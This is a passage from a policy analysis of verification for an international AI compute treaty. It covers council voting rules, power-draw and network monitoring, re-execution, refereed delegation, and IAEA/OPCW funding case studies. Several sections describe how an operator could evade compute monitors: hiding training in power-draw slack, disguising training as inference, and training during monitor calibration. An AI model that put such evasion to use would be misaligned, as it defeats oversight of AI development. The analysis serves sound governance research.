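Calling the cluster military would not exempt it, but it might get A gentler treatment, because both drafts adapt monitoring to the sensitivity of the site. The coalition draft mentions giving foreign inspectors less physical access and using more automated checks, since intelligence agencies and armed forces may own large clusters that have nothing to do with AI. But the site A most wants to keep foreigners out of could also be the best place for a secret training run.

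### When the accused has a vote

In the agency draft, no rule prevents a country facing inspection from voting on its own case. If it has a seat on the council, it has one vote of 15, and the country requesting the inspection needs eight if "a majority of the Executive Council" means a majority of all its members. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats but no veto, so the other members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre even if that country's government objected.

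A could still win by finding seven other states that would vote no or abstain. It might need fewer allies, because the council cannot meet without two-thirds of its members. If A and five others stayed away, only nine would be present, one short of the ten required. The draft sets no penalty for staying away to prevent a vote.

The coalition draft gives A a much easier defence if A is the United States or China. Article X requires the council's consensus for a challenge inspection, and no clause excludes the accused from the decision. This implies that either power could block an inspection of its own territory by withholding its agreement, though Scher and colleagues do not say so outright.

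The same reasoning applies to a finding of breach, but with slightly less certainty, because Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions and does not define the word. B could argue that a finding about past conduct is not proactive. A would have the better argument, because a finding leads directly to new restrictions or sanctions, and MIRI says in its summary that the council carries out its governance functions by unanimous consensus. The council has only two members, so without consensus one power could find the other in breach on its own.

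The summary also describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. It could be neutral in a dispute between Britain and Japan, for example. It might also act faster than its 15-member counterpart, since only two governments have to agree, though either superpower could block a decision to protect the accused country. In a dispute between the United States and China, however, the two governments deciding the case would also be the accuser and the accused.

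A could also veto some actions by the staff, such as an order to turn off A's chips because the technical body had decided that it could not verify them. The coalition draft adds the possibility of remote switches that the council could use to disable chips. These would work against a third country or a company but not against a council member, because the council could not agree to use them.

Majority rule is better than a veto for producing a ruling against a great power. But great powers may refuse to join on those terms, as several have refused to join the International Criminal Court. Scher and colleagues say the strongest states will sign only if the agreement serves their national security. Their draft is more likely to meet that condition, but partly because it protects those states from an official finding against them.

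### Starting an inspection or stopping one

Both drafts take challenge inspections from the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues quote its rule that each member has the right to request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, but they do not adopt the voting rule that makes this right effective.

Under Article IX of the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it. The council has 12 hours to do so and needs the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. It may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

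The two AI drafts reverse this rule by requiring the council to approve an inspection before it can happen. To keep inspectors out under the Convention, A would need 31 other states on its side. Under the agency draft, it would need eight of 15 members, which can include A itself, to withhold their support. Under the coalition draft, A could block the inspection alone if it were a council member. The effect is greatest when governments are unsure and abstain, because abstentions help the accuser under the Convention but the accused under the agency draft.

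With the protections already in the drafts, the Convention's rule would expose A to limited abuse and prevent A from blocking a well-founded request. Data centres do give a reason for more caution, because an inspector might see valuable algorithms or military data there, and a rival could request inspections in order to spy. The drafts address this danger by requiring credible information about dangerous activity, letting A reject individual inspectors, allowing only 20 inspections a year and telling inspectors to pass on nothing that is irrelevant to the treaty.

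The drafts could adopt parts of the rule without the rest. A 12-hour limit would fill the gap in the timetable and bring the total from complaint to access to six and a half days. A council of 15 could also easily exclude both parties from the vote, but with a council of two, a dispute between the United States and China would leave nobody to vote. The coalition draft would need more council members, or an outside judge for such cases, to adopt that part of the Convention.

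### Verification by each power for itself

The main defence of the veto is that the United States and China would not rely on the council to catch each other. Article X of the coalition draft commits both to running their own verification programmes, based on their intelligence services. Each promises not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation, and not to hide activities from them. The technical body gives both programmes all its declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Scher and colleagues believe neither power would accept anyone else's analysis as a substitute for its own.

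Arms control offers a precedent in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the later START treaties, which left verification to the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) and did not depend on an international judge. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) makes a broader comparison with military alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. If both governments saw superintelligence as an equally urgent threat, each would have its own reasons to keep the agreement and watch the other, so a formal ruling would matter less.

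The argument is weaker if one government fears superintelligence less than the other does. MIRI considers it plausible that one would be fairly sure of the danger while the other merely had enough doubt to hesitate. The hesitant government might be tempted to continue in secret, and it could veto the inspection. The post also accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat that created them.

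Under the 1987 treaty, the two powers verified each other's compliance. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it too would stop observing the treaty's limits. Both had powerful intelligence services, and better evidence might have persuaded other countries, but the treaty gave neither a way to obtain a decision that bound the other.

Intelligence is also a poor replacement for inspectors when the cluster is as small as A's, because satellites may miss it. In an appendix on finding hidden chips, Scher and colleagues rate satellites as only somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents, about half the size of A's, and do not list electricity monitoring as useful. They rate inspections, sales records and whistleblowers as very useful at that size. The veto would therefore remove one of the best methods for finding small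 clusters, for which the alternatives are weakest.

B could put pressure on A in other ways. If A is China and B the United States, American inspectors could refuse to approve any more Chinese training runs above 10²² FLOP until China explained the 30 days. The United States could also withhold its consent to sales of chip-making equipment to China, which need the council's approval. Such pressure might persuade China to admit inspectors voluntarily. But China could use the same methods against the United States, even if its own declaration was false.

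Article XII gives B a more dangerous option. Any party may take protective actions on credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Except in emergencies, the acting party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it does not need a finding of breach. The United States could decide on its own that the evidence was credible and sabotage A's cluster. It would have to explain its purpose and targets publicly and say under what conditions it would stop.

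The council would then review whether the action was necessary and proportionate. A majority could condemn it under the agency draft, but under the coalition draft the United States could block a finding against its own attack, just as China had blocked the inspection. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security requires it, but they hope the short deadlines in Article XI will encourage states to wait for a ruling before they use force. A state has little reason to wait if the country it accuses can block the ruling.

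In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest a measure that would avoid the veto, though they do not include it in the draft itself. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches inside each other's clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's chips. This is meant to deter a country from leaving the agreement, but it would also let B act against A without a vote or a missile strike. If B had misjudged A's utilisation, it would have destroyed a lawful cluster, and A would have no court to appeal to.

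## Technical studies: what could settle a disputed compute declaration

To rule on the test dispute, an agency would have to check State A's account of its declared run and find out what A's chips did for the other 30 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem similarly. For declared work, inspectors would check that the developer ran the computation it describes and that the resulting model has the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, they would account for all the computing at known data centres and look for hidden chips elsewhere.

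The group, most of whom work at the American research institute RAND, describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables that carry their data, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It calls them *layers* because one may expose a violation that another misses. The study covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so A's cluster is near the lower end of its range.

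### Counting chips

Inspectors could start counting chips today. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that international staff visit data centres, record the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer can spread one training run over many sites.

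Chips could also report their location remotely by answering timed signals, as Belfield suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the several dozen servers needed to send the signals would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its answers. If A extracted the key, another device could answer from the declared address while the chip was used elsewhere.

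Inspectors would confirm by counting that State A's cluster has 2,048 chips, which is one of the four numbers in State B's calculation. The chips' peak speed is public. The other two numbers are the number of days and the utilisation, and inspectors can't learn either by looking at a rack.

### Measuring power and network traffic

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter that A cannot tamper with gives some idea of how much its chips have done. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which A controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work this freedom could conceal. Their energy limit is

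hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] ÷ r_hidden.

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation might plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least a hidden operation might use. The spare overhead comes from uncertainty about cooling and idle power. A cheater would run the declared work as efficiently as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work, so the total would look like that of an honest but inefficient run. The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

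Kimpson and colleagues took measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, a power reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule they designed to evade the meter still hid work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions, which include re-running the declared work under the conditions observed.

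Applying these fractions roughly to A's cluster shows what a power meter could add. At peak speed, the chips could perform about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 days. Hiding 0.41 of that would conceal 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times the treaty limit. Hiding 0.059, the study's best case, would conceal about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, too little for a separate illegal run. But if A had used it to train the declared model further, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over the limit.

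Fast changes in a chip's power use also reveal the type of work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. Their program used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models.

They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested a detection program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. The program caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth mixed short updates to a small share of the parameters with ordinary inference, and the program caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a test for the brief dip in power that accompanies each update raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. With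 a 69% slowdown, A's cluster could have done only about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP of training in the 30 days, which is below the limit for a separate run.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current a chip draws during its declared work and set a monitor to flag anything else, an approach that needs no examples of training. Over a day of tests, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But an alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, since the monitor reacted the same way to non-AI work. Kimpson compares the alarms to anomalies under nuclear safeguards, which start an investigation but do not prove a violation.

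An operator could defeat the monitor by running undeclared training while inspectors record the declared work to set the alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording of this kind, the monitor missed every instance of the best-hidden training and raised no alarm that would have revealed the fault. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording and later test the monitor by running training of their own.

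Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson used a model of 168 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of A's. The only evidence for whole data centres comes from simulations. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham say that claims about what an outside sensor would detect are only predictions until someone takes readings from the chips and the external meter at the same time.

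Network traffic offers a separate check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute *hashes* of the traffic, short codes that change if the data changes, and send inspectors only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later pick a hash at random and demand the data behind it. The operator could not substitute other data, because it would give a different hash. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

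Optical splitters would let A see exactly what the inspectors receive, so the two sides would not need to agree on a processor they both trust. The device is meant to stop A from sending the results of secret training out over the network unnoticed. It would not prevent the training itself, and it depends on guards to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk.

Slow cables are a simpler precaution, and both MIRI drafts allow them. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. This may not prevent large training runs for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, half the size of A's, across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

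### Records made by the chips

Like sensors and taps, records kept by the chips help only if the agency arranged for them in advance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the first detailed scheme for checking training through stored copies of a model, and the scheme relies on such records. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and save a hash of the copy. If the moments were predictable, the operator could swap in a harmless model just before each one. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the operator would have to show which training run produced each hash.

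A small sample of chips can be enough when the illegal run is large. In Shavit's scheme, copies saved during the first 10²⁴ FLOP of a run don't show a violation, because the developer could have stopped at that limit. He therefore calculates the chance of catching a run that reaches at least twice the limit, and B's figure is that high. Even at peak speed, the illegal second half would have kept at least 386 of A's 2,048 chips busy for the whole 30 days. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, his formula gives a 90% chance of catching the run by checking 12 randomly chosen chips.

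Worldwide monitoring would take many more people. Shavit estimates that finding runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million fast chips would take about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had somewhat more, 280, in 2021. A lower limit may be safer, but the number of samples rises in proportion as the limit falls, so the 10²⁴ limit in the test dispute would require about 2,300 inspectors.

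The operator holds the chips and can attack them physically. Shavit expects that a determined state could defeat a chip's security, but thinks inspectors could find the damage afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also argues that chips need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces. The IAEA's seals work in much the same way. Older chips may lack the necessary features. Shavit's proposal would also have to exempt some chips used for other scientific work until there is a reliable way to distinguish that work from training.

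A meter inside each chip that counted its operations would be a more direct check on A's or B's total, because nobody would have to guess utilisation. The H100 already has such counters, but NVIDIA designed them for finding faults, and the operator can access them through the chip's software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates that secure mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

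Another possibility is a secure processor beside the chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone breaks in. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### Running part of the work again

Shavit would also require A to keep a *training transcript* containing the program's settings, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints). The idea builds on Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method for proving who trained a model. Inspectors would check a sample of the declared work by *re-execution*, which means repeating the training from one checkpoint to the next and seeing whether the result is close to the saved copy.

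To protect its secrets, A would at first hand over only hashes. It would supply the data and checkpoints later, inside a *trusted cluster*, a set of computers cut off from outside networks that A and the inspectors both trust. The cluster could be fairly small. If A had saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating ten of the stretches of training between them would take 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about three days on 64 H100s at 40% utilisation. Ten checks would almost certainly expose a transcript in which half the stretches were false, but if only one stretch were false, they would have a 1% chance of finding it.

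The larger problem is that A could forge a transcript that passes the test. A knows how it really trained the model and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the training. Researchers have already fooled early versions of Proof-of-Learning. In the test dispute, A might have trained one model on 24 trillion tokens and present this as four legal runs, each starting where the last one stopped. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random values that A can reproduce from a short code. He also suggests that A commit to its data and settings before training, though this is difficult when the model's own behaviour generates the data. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open problem.

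Inspectors could check A's claim about inference in a similar way, by repeating a random sample of the answers it says its model gave. If hashed traffic fixed the time of each answer, A could not invent the records after B complained. Suppose A had trained secretly for 14 of the 30 days and made up the inference records for those days. Ten random checks would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one made-up record. But real answers might have taken much less computing than A claims, so inspectors would need a good estimate of how long the work should take. Baker and colleagues also list this as an open problem.

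### Refereed delegation

If the agency's re-execution gives a different result from A's, someone has to find out who made the mistake, preferably without repeating the whole run. *Refereed delegation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) lets a referee with very little computing power do this. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to machine learning.

Suppose A's declared run has a million steps, each of which processes 6 million tokens and then adjusts the parameters. Two parties run the same program from the same starting point and commit to a hash of the model after every step, so neither can change its account later. If they agree about the start but not the end, there must be a first step on which they disagree. The referee asks for both hashes from step 500,000. If the hashes match, the first disagreement is in the second half of the run, and if they differ, it is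 in the first half. Each round halves the range, so 20 rounds are enough to find the step (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

The referee then needs to repeat only that step:

7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 10⁶ = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The referee starts from the last state on which the parties agree, recomputes the next step, and rejects any party whose next hash does not match the referee's result. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and would finish that step in half an hour. Recomputing the whole run would take it about 57 years.

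The half hour covers only arithmetic. Stored as 32-bit numbers, A's parameters and the other values the training program keeps for each one would take up about 240 gigabytes, three times the memory of an H100. Arun and colleagues therefore add a second phase that narrows the dispute to one operation within the step, such as a single matrix multiplication. This reduces the resources the referee needs by a factor of about a hundred.

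They also avoid hashing the model after every step, which would greatly slow training. Hashing a model of 8 billion parameters took about 15 seconds on their test computer, while A's cluster would finish a training step in 0.9 seconds. Instead, each party saves perhaps 100 checkpoints during the run. Once the referee has found the first mismatch, the parties repeat only the steps between it and the previous checkpoint, saving 100 more checkpoints as they go. Three rounds are enough to find the first mismatched step in a run of a million, and each party repeats about 1% of the training.

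The method guarantees the right answer only if at least one party is honest. If both lie, the referee accepts one of the false results.

### When two honest computers disagree

Rounding can make the procedure go wrong even when nobody cheats. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. AI chips do many additions at once, and different chips do them in different orders. Even a tiny difference changes the hash completely, so two honest parties could disagree from the first step. The referee would then find a rounding difference and might blame an honest party for it.

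Arun and colleagues solve this by making every chip perform the order-sensitive operations in the same sequence, which leaves some of its capacity unused. Training a model of 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on an older, smaller chip. Their software handled only one chip at a time, whereas A's run used 2,048. It also handled only 32-bit numbers, and developers mostly train with smaller formats. A treaty that relied on exact matching would have to require developers to use such software from the start, because otherwise nobody could reproduce their runs later.

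Newer methods accept small differences instead. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the operator commits to hashes of intermediate results and an auditor later repeats chosen parts of the calculation, allowing for rounding. *OVIG* (2026) applies an experimentally set tolerance to gradients, the values the training program uses to change each parameter. Both approaches suit ordinary training better than exact matching does. But somebody has to set the tolerance, and A and B could argue over whether it is loose enough to hide a false record. Rounding differences also build up over time, so inspectors would have to repeat only short stretches of the calculation.

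### What the referee could not decide

Refereed delegation would not settle the test dispute, even with perfectly reproducible chips. To repeat the declared run, B would need A's code and data and about ten days on a similar cluster. If A had described the run honestly, B would get the same result, so the referee would have nothing to decide and the 30 days would remain unexplained.

B alleges that A carried out a different run, but B has no record of it. B therefore cannot supply a starting point, any data or a list of hashes to compare with A's, and A won't provide them for a run it denies. The referee can only decide between two accounts of the same computation, so it cannot search for a run that nobody has described.

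The method would be more useful in a dispute between A and the agency. If inspectors repeated a sample of A's inference or training and got a different result, a referee could identify the operation that caused the difference. A could then challenge a mistaken finding quickly and with little effort.

### Evidence from people

Staff may remember a training run even if the machines have left no records of it. A secret run on 2,048 chips would probably involve engineers and data-centre operators, and one of them could tell inspectors what happened during the 30 days or where to look for a deleted file. They are unlikely to recall an exact number of FLOP, but they can explain why A started a job and who ordered the logs to be erased.

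Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work, and point to strong precedents. Baker and colleagues say they could be set up quickly but that their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. Small, carefully chosen teams would be the hardest to expose this way. National intelligence could help in such cases, and B may be able to collect it without A's cooperation, but other states would find it hard to check.

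### How soon an agency could use these methods

The most mature methods need the most access. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most technical approaches need years of research, but that physical inspections can often replace them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are among the least developed. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade both the on-chip and off-chip verification layers until research makes substantial progress.

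| Evidence | What it could show about A's cluster | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | How many chips are there | Usable now, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Power sensors | Whether chips departed from their declared work | Tested on single chips by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the declared work | A design; Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months |
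| On-chip meters | How many operations the chips performed | Up to eight years before wide use, on the estimates in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Re-execution | Whether the declared work gives the declared result | Needs trusted clusters and protection against forged records, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know about the 30 days | Usable with little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |

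Experts disagree widely about verification hardware that would satisfy rival states. The most optimistic estimate that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected in 2025 was that it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was "total impossibility". The 2026 tests make the optimistic view somewhat more plausible for power sensors, but no one has yet shown that the sensors work on a large cluster run by a government that is trying to cheat.

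Waiting for better hardware is also risky, because the scheme depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this concentration may not last much longer than the research and installation would take.

### Which questions the evidence can answer

Computation can settle questions about a training run that A has declared and recorded. Inspectors can count the model's parameters, repeat samples of the training and calculate the FLOP using the treaty's rule. If A and the agency get different results, a referee can find the first operation where their results differ. These questions suit a technical secretariat best, because anyone with the same records and software should get the same answer.

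To determine whether there was a second run, the agency needs an account of all the chip time, which Baker and colleagues call *compute accounting*. The agency adds up the work it has verified, subtracts that from what the cluster could have done and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. A separate run at the limit would take A's cluster about 14 days at 40% utilisation, so A could rule one out by accounting for about 16 of the 30 days. But the declared model was only 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP short of the limit, which is four days' work for the cluster. To rule out further training of that model, A would have to account for about 26 days.

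A higher assumed utilisation makes A's task harder. If hidden training could reach 50%, the four days would shrink to about three. Hidden chips at another site would invalidate the account, so the agency also needs a reliable chip register.

Other questions require expert judgement. A power sensor alarm may have an innocent cause, and an engineer may have a plausible reason for deleting a log. Experts can weigh such explanations against the physical evidence, but honest experts may disagree, and their governments will notice which side each takes.

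Model audits also belong here, although computers can do part of the work. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, some recent chips can run an agreed test on a secret model and reveal only the score, though the Board doubts that this would stay secure against every state. A referee could then confirm that the test ran correctly on the right model. Baker and colleagues point out that a verified score does not show whether the test measures the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. An agency might therefore still have no agreed answer on whether the model is safe.

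## Case studies of older agencies: staff, money and independence

People have to interpret the power readings, training records and interviews, and they need an employer that governments cannot easily pressure. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, have dealt for decades with members that pay late, bar inspectors or reject reports. Several groups of researchers have studied that history for lessons about AI.

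### Five security agreements

Akash Wasil, a co-author of the compute-cap treaty, led a study of five agreements on *dual-use* technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines what each agreement was for, what powers it created, who governed it and what happened when a member seemed to break it.

| Agreement | Who inspects | Who decides | What went wrong |
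|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | International staff | A board of 35 states | An exile group, not the agency, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 |
| START nuclear treaties | The United States and Russia inspect each other | A commission of the two, by consensus | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International staff | A council of 41 states and a conference of all members | Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons |
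| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | Nobody | All members, by consensus | Russia obstructed updates to the control lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | Meetings of members | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, largely because the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, did so badly. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, but other governments learned how large it was only after two of its leading figures defected in 1989 and 1992.

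Iran's case complicates the comparison. The IAEA had inspectors when Iran began its secret nuclear programme, but an opposition group revealed the programme. Inspectors then went in and found a violation. Five cases also can't separate the effect of inspectors from the other differences between nuclear and biological weapons. They do show that inspectors can investigate an accusation and reach a finding, which the biological convention gives its members no way to do.

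In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. It worried that the plan would expose companies' secrets, and its ambassador argued that a cheat could still hide work at sites that countries did not have to declare. Governments could raise both objections to AI inspections.

### Which IAEA tools would work for AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's verification tools one at a time, whereas many critics reject an IAEA for AI because nuclear technology and AI are so different. Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each tool and judged how technically difficult it would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could start. The IAEA gets its information from states' own reports, its inspections, and other material such as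 news and satellite images. Krawec thinks the system works because analysts compare these sources with one another.

Of the three tools she discusses in detail, she rates a database of public information the most feasible. IAEA software collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries for their assigned countries. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting as medium, because AI companies already publish some safety information about their models but would have to agree to publish more. She rates a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre as low, because it needs an agency with the power to demand it.

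A public database would be the easiest tool but the least useful in the test dispute. It might reveal that State A had bought 2,048 chips, but it could not show what State A did with them during the 30 unexplained days. The inventory would at least give inspectors a confidential list to check against the racks. The feasibility ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Krawec did not test how much cheating each tool would catch.

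### Does wider membership weaken inspection?

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements. An analysis of 128 of them, dating from 1817 to 2021, found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). A team at a 2026 hackathon coded 128 agreements from the same database for *access* (authority to inspect), *recourse* (ability to challenge a finding) and *burden* (weight of reporting and compliance duties). Access and burden tended to rise together, while recourse lagged behind. Inspection and heavy duties were concentrated in agreements between two parties, whereas agreements with more members offered more consultation but weaker powers to inspect.

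This pattern suggests that an AI agency open to every state might have little power, but findings from two other teams give some reason to doubt that. The teams worked with the database at a two-day event in April 2026 and studied 99 inspection mechanisms from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that in 58 of the 61 mechanisms between two states, the parties inspected each other. Of the mechanisms with more than two states, 47% used an international body. International bodies ran only 21% of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that allowed challenge inspections. Their inspectors also had access to broader areas, while states inspecting each other looked more closely at particular items.

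Both results can be true because most agreements with many members have weak inspection or none, but the few that created an inspectorate gave it some of the strongest powers in the database. The number of members probably matters less than whether they were willing to set up an inspectorate. These counts describe what treaties allow, which may differ from what governments let inspectors do.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use the same 99 mechanisms to argue for a new international inspectorate. International bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The inspectorate would therefore monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing continuously, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Anomalies in the data would trigger some inspections automatically, because states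 have been reluctant to request a formal challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally.

An automatic trigger would prevent A's friends from blocking an inspection, but it would need a high threshold. Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, A's cluster would produce about 5,600 false alarms a day, though a single alarm is a poor basis for an estimate.

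### Who pays, and who pays late

In principle, assessed contributions protect an agency's independence because members owe the money whatever the inspectors report. The IAEA calculates each member's share from the UN's scale, so a government can't bargain over its share after an unwelcome finding. With voluntary funding, donors choose which work to support.

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. The secretariat had asked for an increase to match inflation, but members agreed only to the previous year's amount, which cut the proposal by €51 million over two years. Another €187.6 million of planned work, about a quarter of the total for 2026, depends on extra contributions outside the regular budget.

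Voluntary funding gives donors influence over the IAEA, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, an Asia-Pacific Leadership Network column by John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA directors-general. Some governments insisted on a small regular budget and then paid voluntarily for the programmes they considered vital. An AI agency funded this way might have plenty of money to inspect a donor's rivals but very little to inspect the donor.

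| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget, 2026 | €442.1 million | €83 million |
| Inspectors | 280 in 2021, according to Shavit; about 800, according to Carlson and Tilemann | About 100, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
| Unpaid contributions | €124.2 million in May 2026 | A large part of a shortfall of about €21 million in November 2026 |

The two figures for IAEA inspectors are too far apart to reflect growth alone. The higher one may include staff who support inspections from Vienna.

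Both agencies depend on members paying their assessed contributions, and both are short of cash. In May 2026 the EU (2026) expressed strong concern about the IAEA's unpaid contributions of €124.2 million, or 28% of a year's regular budget. A month later the director-general warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The agency had a similar crisis in 2023, when members owed more than €200 million and the director-general said he might soon be unable to pay salaries or keep the lights on (World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*).

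Carlson and Tilemann say the United States and China together contribute 45% of the IAEA's budget, and they call the two countries' late payments "bullying behaviour". The threat of losing voting rights does little to stop late payment, because a country loses its vote only when its arrears reach two years' contributions, so a government can pay a year late every year and still vote.

The OPCW's budget crisis shows how much damage one large contributor can do by not paying its dues. In November 2026 its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the annual budget was missing and that the agency had used up its €8 million reserve, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The reserve was enough for about five weeks. By October, the United States had paid 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year, and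 the unpaid €13.6 million made up roughly two-thirds of the gap. Dallafior planned to pause operations in December, possibly including work to destroy chemical weapons in Syria.

The United States does not seem to have withheld the money because of a particular finding. The Trump administration has complained of waste across the UN system, and the State Department had listed both agencies as serving American interests (Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). But a shortage of money can determine which cases an agency investigates. Greg Koblentz, a weapons expert, told Reuters that the OPCW would be unable to open new investigations into Russia's use of chemical weapons in Ukraine or Sudan's production and use of them.

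A larger reserve and the right to keep unspent money would both help an AI agency withstand late payments. The UN has to credit unspent funds to its members even when they never paid the money in, so late payments in one year leave it with less cash the next. Neither measure would be enough for an agency with only two contributors, like the one in MIRI's coalition draft.

### The director-general and the staff

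To be appointed, the IAEA's director-general needs the support of two-thirds of the Board and the approval of the General Conference. The term is four years. OPCW directors-general also serve four-year terms and can serve no more than two. If members can't easily dismiss them, a fixed term lets directors-general publish an unwelcome report without immediately risking their jobs.

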